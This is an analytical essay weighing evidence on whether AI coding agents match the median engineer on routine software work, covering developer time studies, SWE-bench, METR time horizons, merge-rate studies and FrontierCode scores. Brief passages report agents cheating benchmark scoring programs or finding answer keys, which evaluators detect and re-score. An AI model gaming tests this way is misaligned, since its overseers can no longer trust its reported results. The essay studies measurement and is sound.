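Coding also includes a great deal of reading. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues separated reading from writing by recording 78 professional developers on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks. The researchers' software logged keyboard and mouse activity in every application, including web browsers and document editors. They then sorted the time into comprehension (such as reading code or studying a program's output), navigation (searching and clicking through to the right place), editing, and everything else.

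Comprehension took 58% of developers' active project time at the computer, navigation 24% and editing 5%. The researchers left out meetings and idle periods. They recorded 3,148 hours, or about four hours per person per working day. On an average day, a developer spent about two hours and 20 minutes on comprehension and 12 minutes on editing.

Developers spent 52% to 64% of their time on comprehension, depending on the project. The share was higher on projects that had already released their software, and higher for junior developers than for senior ones.

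*Source Code Comprehension* (2023) repeats an even higher figure, 70%, from a study by Minelli and colleagues. Xia and colleagues point out that only seven of the 18 people in that study were professionals, and that three doctoral students supplied more than 85% of the data. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) still cites a range of 58% to 70%, although both figures predate coding agents.

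Whether all this reading counts against the premise depends on why it takes so long. Xia and colleagues replayed 200 sessions in which a developer spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension, and assigned each session one or more causes. Missing or inadequate code comments were a cause in 92 sessions, repeated web searches in 83, missing or unclear documents in 79, and meaningless names in 75. In one session, a developer looking for a bug spent half an hour on a piece of stock-trading code more than 2,000 lines long. In another, a developer spent over two hours on a requirement because its rules for transferring funds were too short and unclear.

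An agent can read 2,000 badly named lines in seconds, so that half hour was due to slow human reading rather than the difficulty of the task. Reading faster doesn't help with the fund-transfer rule if the document leaves out what should happen, because somebody has to ask or decide. Five of the ten developers the researchers interviewed also mentioned unfamiliarity with the business as a cause. None of the 200 sessions fell into that category, perhaps because such unfamiliarity is hard to see in a screen recording.

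The 58% is therefore a mixture, and the study can't show how much of it an agent would remove. It does show that typing code is a tiny part of the work, so the premise can hold only if "routine" also includes finding where the code should go and working out what to write.

### Fixing, adapting and extending

The forecast also assumes that engineers spend much of their time fixing bugs. The standard evidence on this dates from 1978, when Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins published *Characteristics of application software maintenance*, based on questionnaire replies from 69 of 120 organisations. They divided maintenance, the work on software already in use, into corrective work (fixing faults), adaptive work (keeping up with changes in data, hardware and other software) and perfective work (mostly adding what users ask for). Corrective work took 17.4% of the maintenance effort, adaptive 18.2% and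 perfective 60.3%.

Lientz and Swanson then surveyed 487 organisations. People have mixed up the two surveys ever since, and DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* takes the detailed results from their 1980 book.

| Maintenance work | Share of effort |
|---|---|
| Emergency fixes | 12.4% |
| Routine debugging | 9.3% |
| Changes to data inputs and files | 17.4% |
| Changes to hardware and system software | 6.2% |
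| Enhancements for customers | 41.8% |
| Better documentation | 5.5% |
| Optimisation | 4.0% |
| Other | 3.4% |

Staff spent about half their time on maintenance. Fixing faults took about a fifth of that, or roughly 11% of their working time, and more than half of that fixing was emergency work. Bug fixing during new development would add something to this figure. The 11% is close to the 10% and 14% that developers reported decades later.

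Counting changes gives a very different result. *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (Schach, Jin and colleagues, 2003) classified the changes in the histories of a commercial real-time product, the core of the Linux operating system, and GCC, a set of programs that translate source code into a form computers can run. It found that 53% to 57% of the changes were corrective, depending on how finely they were divided, which is more than three times the 1978 figure.

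Schach and colleagues suspected that the survey was wrong. The managers had estimated the percentages from memory or whatever records they kept, and only 49% said they had reasonably accurate data. Even that seemed doubtful, since few organisations collected such detailed records in 1978. Managers may also have wanted to make their software look good. But the surveys covered business data processing, which is closer to the work the forecast covers than an operating system or a compiler is, and the later self-reports suggest that the managers were roughly right about hours.

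The two results also measure different things. Fixes can make up more than half of all changes and still take much less than half of engineers' time. The evidence better supports the claim that many changes are bug fixes than the claim that engineers spend much of their time fixing bugs.

None of these percentages is very reliable. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* tells students that the textbook figures come from studies in the early 1980s and probably no longer hold, but that "they are all we have".

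### No figure for CRUD

None of these studies measures how much of the work is CRUD. The nearest categories are Lientz and Swanson's enhancements for customers and changes to data inputs and files, which together took 59% of maintenance effort. If all of that was CRUD, then CRUD took about 30% of staff time, plus whatever part it made up of new development. But an enhancement can be as simple as an extra column in a report or as complex as support for a second currency, so the real share could be much lower.

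A good measurement would start with a random sample of tickets from many firms. People who know each system would rate every ticket on the four properties before anyone started work, and the firm would then record the hours spent on it. The ratings should come first because a bug that took three days to find can look like a one-line change once it is fixed.

The tasks developers delegate to AI could indirectly measure how much of their work is routine, since people presumably delegate the dull parts first. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that developers would like to delegate mundane tasks and keep control of the creative and complex ones, but this preference doesn't show how much of their work is mundane. Records of actual delegation would also be an imperfect measure by now, because some engineers hand agents hours of work at a time, not all of it necessarily routine.

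### Lines, tickets, hours and value

"Most of the work" can mean most of the lines of code, tickets, hours or value, and these four shares can differ widely. Suppose the boiler firm has two engineers. The table shows invented numbers for one month of their work.

| Work | Tickets | Lines changed | Hours | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fields, forms and reports | 28 | 5,600 | 84 | £10,000 |
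| Simple bug fixes | 8 | 200 | 16 | £2,000 |
| Finding the cause of the double payments | 1 | 1 | 40 | £18,000 |
| Moving to a new billing company | 3 | 1,200 | 100 | £30,000 |
| Meetings, email and support | 0 | 0 | 80 | Included above |
| **Routine share (top two rows)** | **90%** | **83%** | **31%** | **20%** |

The share of software engineering that looks routine depends on whether it is measured by tickets or by hours. In the same month, routine work can make up nine tenths of the tickets but less than a third of the hours logged.

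If a share *p* of tickets is routine and the others take *k* times as long on average, routine tickets take up *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)) of the hours spent on tickets. That share is below half when *k* is greater than *p* / (1 − *p*). If 80% of tickets are routine, they take up less than half the hours when the others take more than four times as long on average. If 90% are routine, the others have to take more than nine times as long, for example a little over a working day instead of an hour.

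Differences of that size are plausible. Schach and colleagues note that a change log counts a one-line correction to a comment the same as the complete rewrite of a large module. They also cite a finding that a fix takes about 1.8 times as much effort as an improvement of similar size.

Another weakness of ticket counts is that they depend on how engineers divide the work. If the two engineers split the billing move into 30 small, precise tickets instead of three large ones, the routine share of tickets would rise from 90% to nearly 99%. The move would be no easier, because the engineers would still have to do the difficult thinking when they wrote the tickets, and the count would not include that work.

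Measuring work by lines of code also favours the premise, because CRUD code is long and repetitive while a hard diagnosis may produce only one line. More code also doesn't always mean proportionally more finished software. MIT Sloan describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI tools substantially boost developers' productivity but that the gains don't necessarily carry through to final outcomes.

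The routine share of value is the hardest share to measure. The amounts in the table assume that the firm knows what would have happened without each change, which firms rarely know. This share isn't necessarily low. If the law requires a cancellation button, an hour of routine work to add one may save the firm from a large fine. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), the economist James Bessen offers a judgment, rather than a measurement, of where value lies. He puts much of the remaining human contribution outside writing code, and says that in the near future people will still have to design new products and verify that the software matches the design.

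### How far the premise holds

The best argument for the premise is that most developers look after ordinary business software. Bessen counted 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, and only a small share of them can be building operating systems, compilers or AI models. The others mostly work on systems such as orders, payroll and bookings, where a new request usually resembles an earlier one. Lientz and Swanson's results are consistent with this, since enhancements for customers were by far the largest item in maintenance. It is reasonable to believe that most tickets and lines of code at firms with such systems are routine, though nobody has counted them properly.

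In the older Microsoft figures, coding, bug fixing, testing and code review took 44% of the day, or 48% excluding breaks. If only these four activities can be routine, routine work takes up less than half of working hours, even if all the time spent on them is routine.

Supporters can reply that some of the other hours are routine too. If three quarters of the time spent on those four activities is routine, a little over a quarter of the remaining time would have to be routine for the total to pass half. That isn't a demanding condition, because much of the remaining time goes to status updates, paperwork and meetings that are needed only because several people have to divide up the work.

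But this reply makes the second premise harder to defend. Anyone who counts those hours as routine also has to show that AI does that work as well as the median engineer, and coding benchmarks don't test tasks like chasing a colleague for an answer or noticing in a meeting that two people want different things.

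## How well AI does clearly specified, checkable tasks

The second premise, that AI does routine work at least as well as the median engineer, should be easiest to defend on coding benchmarks, because their tasks are clearly described and software can check the answers. If agents can't match the median engineer on these tasks, they are unlikely to do so on work that is harder to specify or check.

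### How a test-graded benchmark works

In a test-graded benchmark, an answer counts as correct if it passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from the public history of twelve popular Python projects. As Brand and Denain explain, its makers looked for merged pull requests that fixed a reported problem and added or changed tests. For each one, they went back to the codebase as it was just before the fix.

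The model gets this old codebase and the text of the problem report, and has to write a fix without seeing the human fix or the tests that came with it. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests, and the model's fix has to pass both. The tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check whether the bug is gone. The tests that passed both before and after it check whether the model has broken something else.

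Three people checked each of about 1,600 candidate tasks, and their judgments ruled out more than two thirds of the tasks. The reviewers also estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need for each fix.

| Estimated human time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
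| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | Not given |

These time estimates may be too low. METR asked engineers to fix six of the problems. Four were rated under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to prove much, and the engineers may not have known the projects, but the results suggest that a fix that is quick for an insider can take a newcomer an hour.

Nearly half the benchmark's tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites that many firms use for CRUD applications. These tasks are repairs to the framework itself, not to the applications firms build with it, so the benchmark is less like ordinary business programming than it looks.

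Scores rose quickly. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 33% of the tasks in one harness and 23% in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached 70% in a custom harness. By June 2025, the five leading entries had between them solved 83% of the tasks. Brand and Denain examined a sample of the unsolved tasks and estimated that 5% to 10% of all the benchmark's tasks were faulty, so even a perfect engineer might not score 100%.

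### Two benchmarks that OpenAI gave up

In 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes this to faults in the benchmark's design and to contamination, meaning that models have seen the tasks or their answers in training. The benchmark's twelve projects are all public, and half the problem reports date from 2020 or earlier. A model may therefore remember a fix instead of working it out, and remembered fixes are no use in a company's private codebase.

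OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited this benchmark, using an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher examined the flagged tasks and found 200 broken ones (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced software engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

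The auditors found four kinds of fault. Some tests require details that the description doesn't mention, so they reject correct answers. Some descriptions leave out whole requirements that the hidden tests check. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Some descriptions point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the full set must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passes every sound one. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests let through. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail the description left out. Overly strict tests may also be failing good work. The 80% score could therefore overstate or understate the model's real success rate.

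Terminal-Bench, from the Laude Institute, tests how well agents carry out tasks through a command line. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* combines a newer version, 4.1, which has 66 tasks, with two other benchmarks in its index of coding agents. The index uses no version of SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, averages the results, and reports how often an agent would have passed but got a zero for breaking the rules. This matters because an agent that finds the answer key can pass a test without doing the work.

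Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says that the best models soon solve nearly every task in most coding benchmarks. Cognition had an interest in saying this, since it sells a coding agent and was introducing its own benchmark, but the history of SWE-bench supports the claim. When scores on new and harder tasks rise this fast, agents are probably getting better at this kind of work and not only memorising old answers.

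We can't tell from these scores how the median engineer would do. Each SWE-bench task was solved by someone, but that person may have been the project's leading expert and could discuss the problem with other maintainers. The median engineer, given the same report and an unfamiliar codebase, would probably score well below 100%. Without a human score, a model at 80% could be ahead of the median engineer or behind.

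### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon compares AI with people more directly, because people attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced this measure and found that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble with long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

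The version of the test that METR used until the autumn of 2026 had 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR hires professionals to do the tasks against the clock, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four human attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

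The agent then attempts each task six times. METR's reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program, and re-score them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the 50% horizon and *b* for the steepness of the curve, the formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. A larger *b* means that the success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. METR (2026) also gives the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*), which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*) for 80%.

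Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Putting the 80% horizon into the formula gives (8/40)^*b* = 1/4, so *b* = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. For a four-hour task, (4/40)^0.86 is about 0.138, so the agent's chance of success is *p* = 1/1.138, or about 88%.

| Human time for the task | Agent's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 96% |
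| 4 hours | 88% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 23% |

These numbers are invented, but the five-fold gap between the two horizons is realistic, since the trend Redwood Research calculated in late 2025 had a similar gap. The table also shows that an agent with a long horizon isn't necessarily dependable. At 99% reliability, this agent's horizon would be about 12 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, because they can often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things.

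The 88% success rate is also an average across four-hour tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. An agent's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests, but an employer who learned which tasks an agent fails could avoid many of the failures by giving those tasks to people.

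### METR's November 2026 update

By the spring, METR was running short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. It needs such tasks to set an upper limit on a model's ability, according to Understanding AI. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The results had also become sensitive to small choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

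On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new test includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, gives the main numbers: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models can do is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

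A working week is about 40 hours, well above the 24 hours Cotra predicted in January for the end of 2026 but below the 100 hours she guessed in March. At the reported pace, the horizon would grow by about 30% between the update and the forecast's deadline, so the last weeks of the year are unlikely to change the conclusion about tasks like these.

The figure is less certain than "a working week" suggests. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already very imprecise, and longer tasks have made it harder to establish how long people take. Timing several professionals for a week each is expensive, so METR estimates the human times for the added tasks instead of measuring them, and a wrong estimate would shift the whole scale.

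The update also tested models on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Neither task is routine software work, so these results do not count against the second premise. They do suggest that a 40-hour horizon on checkable tasks is little evidence of how well models do tasks where success is hard to define.

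### METR's engineers and the median engineer

METR says the people it times are skilled professionals, most of whom attended a top 100 university worldwide. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and those who do the software tasks have more. According to a review on emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success. They are probably faster than the median engineer on the same task.

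If METR's engineers are faster than the median engineer, the horizon understates AI's position. For example, if METR's typical engineer is at the 75th percentile for speed, the ratio from the programming experiments implies that the median engineer would take about 1.4 times as long, and a 40-hour horizon would become 56 hours of the median engineer's time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested a larger error in the human times, as big as the typical difference between two people. This moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The level of AI ability, which the forecast is about, is therefore much less well established than the pace of progress.

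METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the average. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up, METR records three hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

A 50% success rate on long tasks still beats the median engineer if people succeed only 40% of the time. An analysis discussed under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compared AI with people's own success rates. It originally estimated that AI would reach the human level in early 2026, and a stronger set of human results moved the date to late 2026. This is one of the few estimates that bear directly on the forecast. Its author agreed, however, that METR needs better human data, and the original study stopped people after eight hours, so it could hardly show how often they would finish a week-long task.

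The lack of context among METR's engineers has the opposite effect. They are as new to each task as a new employee or freelancer would be, and METR thinks they take longer than a professional doing equivalent work in a familiar setting. A task that takes them 40 hours might take someone who knows the codebase only two or three days. The horizon therefore suits the task reading of the forecast, which compares an agent with engineers who don't know the codebase, but it overstates AI's ability on the ticket reading, which compares an agent with engineers who do.

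Nguyen and Fithian examined another assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a curve that could bend, fitted it to the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and tested its predictions on tasks they had held back. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. It was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in the test was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Moving from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are ten-fold increases.

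This mostly changes the estimates for older systems, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The best current models are well past that range. But the old tasks went up to only about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond that. If it is flat between 20 and 60 hours, a small improvement in ability could raise a model's horizon from 20 hours to 60. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and they assume that the tasks represent real work.

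The 80% horizon has its own weaknesses. METR's curve has only two parameters, *h* and *b*, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that, as a result, a model's 80% horizon can appear to shrink when the model gets better at very hard tasks. Another re-analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon, but it is more useful to employers because they care more about reliability on short tasks than about success on long ones.

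### Months of work with a test suite

Agents can complete some projects that are far longer than METR's horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, as of March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software projects that are easy and cheap to check and don't require many new ideas. METR's figure at the time was 12 hours. Redwood's estimate assumes a good harness and an AI budget of about what it would cost to have a person do the work.

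Agents do well on these tasks because they can run a test suite, a large collection of automated tests, at any time. An agent can write the suite itself, or several agents can write separate suites so that a mistake in one does less harm. The agent then changes the code, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again. A bad decision wastes some time, but the next test run usually exposes it, and the agent can keep going until fewer tests fail.

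As a rough illustration of how much tests help, suppose a project takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the result. Without tests, the agent has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of success. If tests catch nine in ten mistakes and the agent repairs them, the risk per step falls to 0.1% and the chance of success rises to 90%. The agent could also take on a project ten times as long, with 1,000 steps, and still have about a 37% chance of success. As an agent gets better at noticing and repairing mistakes, each further doubling of the project length it can handle becomes easier than the last.

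Redwood tried this on two software projects that would each take people three to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. One result came close to matching or beating a large commercial program in some respects, but was worse in others and had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Code quality was low, though later changes to the method would probably have made it acceptable in most places.

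Redwood's author had written one or two hours' worth of guidance for the agents, and had to remind them of their priorities, tell them to continue when they stopped too early and ask them to clean up their code. The author also expects the method to work less well for software that depends on clever algorithms or on many computers working at once, because step-by-step repairs are less useful there. Requiring a 90% success rate shortens the horizon from months or years to hours or days.

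Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a benchmark for clearly specified, checkable work. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes its tasks, in which an AI has to recreate an entire program without seeing the source code. Meta's ProgramBench, from May 2026, is similar. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, it has 200 tasks, from small utilities to the database SQLite. The agent gets the program's user instructions and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has to learn anything the instructions leave out by experiment, within a limit of a thousand steps and six hours. Four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions trying out the original program. A task counts as solved only if the agent's version passes every test.

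Rebuilding an existing program is an almost ideal task for an agent, because it can always check the original for the right answer. If the agent doesn't know what should happen when a user enters a negative number, it can enter one and see. The boiler firm's engineers have no such program to consult when support staff ask for a new field. Results on these benchmarks can therefore show that agents can produce a large, working system, but not that they would have known what to build.

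Horizons are much shorter when the checks are poor. Redwood's estimate was that horizons on a random selection of tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third of METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much wider gap at an 80% success rate. Naam extrapolated from a general index of AI ability to estimate that the best models' 80% horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September. OpenAI's figures on its own internal work implied a horizon 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes, and Google's implied about nine minutes.

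Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The gap is also smaller at a lower success rate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is still far less than a working week. AI researchers give their agents these tasks, and many lack the clear instructions and quick checks of routine work. The comparison supports the second premise only for work that has both.

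### Where AI already beats the task median

Agents very probably beat the median engineer on self-contained tasks that take a skilled engineer who is new to the code up to about an hour. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, METR's formula gives a success rate of at least 90% on one-hour tasks unless the 80% horizon is under four hours. To do better, the median engineer would have to complete more than nine in ten such tasks in unfamiliar code, and METR's above-average engineers failed often enough that no human completed some of the tasks. Agents are also several times faster on tasks they complete, and they were already far cheaper in 2025. Most SWE-bench Verified problems are this size, as are many of the simple fixes and extra fields that the forecast covers.

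For tasks that take a day to a week, agents are still clearly faster, but their success is harder to judge. An agent that finishes half of all week-long tasks may well be ahead of the median engineer working without background knowledge, but nobody has had enough engineers spend a week on the same task to find out. The agent's cost also depends on how its failures are caught. If a person has to spend an hour or two checking every result, the agent remains cheap for a 40-hour task. For a 15-minute task, the check could cost more than the agent saves, unless automated tests do it.

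On very large projects with good tests, agents can do months of work with a few hours of human help. No engineer can produce that much in a few hours. But Redwood's horizon allows the AI to cost as much as a person would, so it is not evidence that the AI is cheaper. And no one has given the same project to a group of ordinary engineers and compared the results.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns ordinary tickets at ordinary firms. The public benchmarks use open-source code, specially written tasks or copies of existing programs, while most engineers work on private systems. A direct test would give each of a few hundred recent tickets from many firms to an agent and to several randomly chosen engineers, then have people judge the results without knowing which came from the agent. Human judges are needed because passing the tests is a limited standard. METR has found that agents do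 substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole, and the best score on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, which applies project maintainers' standards, is 45.5%.

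## Whether code that passes tests is good enough to accept

Engineers usually can't merge a change just because it passes the tests. A colleague reviews it first, and may send it back because it is hard to follow, duplicates existing code or fixes the problem in the wrong place. A change is mergeable if the codebase's maintainers would accept it. For the second premise to hold, agents' changes have to do as well as the median engineer's in review, not only on tests.

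### METR's merge study

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that count as correct on SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were small, and the human fixes averaged about 17 lines.

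The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted the change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. They didn't have the automated checks that usually run on every submission, but METR told them the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. METR counted changes that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. When it checked this assumption on 27 tasks, it found only one where a valid fix had failed the tests.

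To check how consistent the maintainers were, METR also mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated them as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

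On this adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The 68% comes from only 47 changes, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this error. With it included, the adjusted gap could be between 16 and 30 points, which is still too large to blame on inconsistent reviewing. The gap also ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one maintainer made all the decisions.

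Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as bad style or ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others that passed the tests but broke something else or didn't properly fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more fixes that didn't properly work. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality, so a model's test score was a poor guide to how a reviewer would react to its code.

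METR also calculated time horizons from the same data. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes if a change only had to pass the tests, but about eight minutes if a maintainer had to accept it. If today's agents had the same ratio, a 40-hour horizon would shrink to about six hours, still longer than many routine tickets take. But the ratio comes from one benchmark of mostly short tasks and may well have changed since.

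METR did not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent used the same harness and had one attempt, with no chance to respond to the reviewer, and METR thought better instructions could probably fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the results are best read as a description of earlier agents. METR did find that acceptance rates were rising about ten points a year more slowly than test scores, but this trend was only weakly significant. The difference shrank to four points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had led the field at their release.

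### Grading for mergeability

More recent evidence comes from Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June. More than 20 developers wrote tasks based on open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a description of what the maintainer wants, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the project's rules on testing and style.

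For each task the maintainer also writes a list of criteria. Some are blocking, which means the maintainer would insist on them before merging, such as correct behaviour, adequate speed or leaving unrelated files alone. The others cover things like readability, where a reviewer might comment on a problem but still accept the change. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

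The grading also covers the agent's own tests, which METR's maintainers had ignored. FrontierCode runs them on the original, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. Ordinary tests check most of the behaviour, and a language model judges style and readability. To find weak spots in the grading, each task's creator tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good but unusual one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

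One task from June shows how strict the criteria can be. Agents had to write a function for printing warnings in a C++ project and use it wherever the program printed one. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would end up there. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion. The objection is sound, though plenty of engineers might write the same code, and a busy reviewer might well approve it.

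Cognition published FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and it puts more weight on thoroughness. Thoroughness criteria are unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one piece of code and the same bug exists in parallel code that does a similar job, a thorough agent fixes both.

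This matters for routine work because such bugs can turn up on simple tickets. Suppose the boiler firm's support staff report that the customer page rejects phone numbers with a plus sign, and the supplier page has its own copy of the faulty check. An agent that repairs only the customer page has done what the ticket asked, but the firm will soon get the same complaint about the supplier page.

The table shows each model's score at the setting where it did best.

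| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

All eight models scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores span 28 points on version 2.0 because the top two lost about ten points and most of the others lost 20 or more. Agents that look almost equally good on smaller tasks can therefore perform very differently on larger changes with less detailed instructions. The forecast is much more likely to come true if it refers to the best one or two models than if it refers to whatever a typical firm uses.

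The share of Opus 5.5's changes that are mergeable by the maintainers' own criteria is probably higher than its overall score of 45.5%. That score is the share of attempts that meet every blocking criterion, multiplied by the average score of those attempts. Since the average can't be more than 100%, the share must be at least 45.5%. If passing attempts scored 80% on average, the share would be about 57%.

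It is harder to say how much models have improved since METR's study. In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in the benchmark's first version and 51.8% on all 150. Opus 5.5's 54.6% on version 1.1 is about 20 points above the first figure but only about three above the second, and the benchmark changed between versions. Neither comparison includes the models METR studied. The October table also omits the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and reports improvements in coding in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best score may already be higher.

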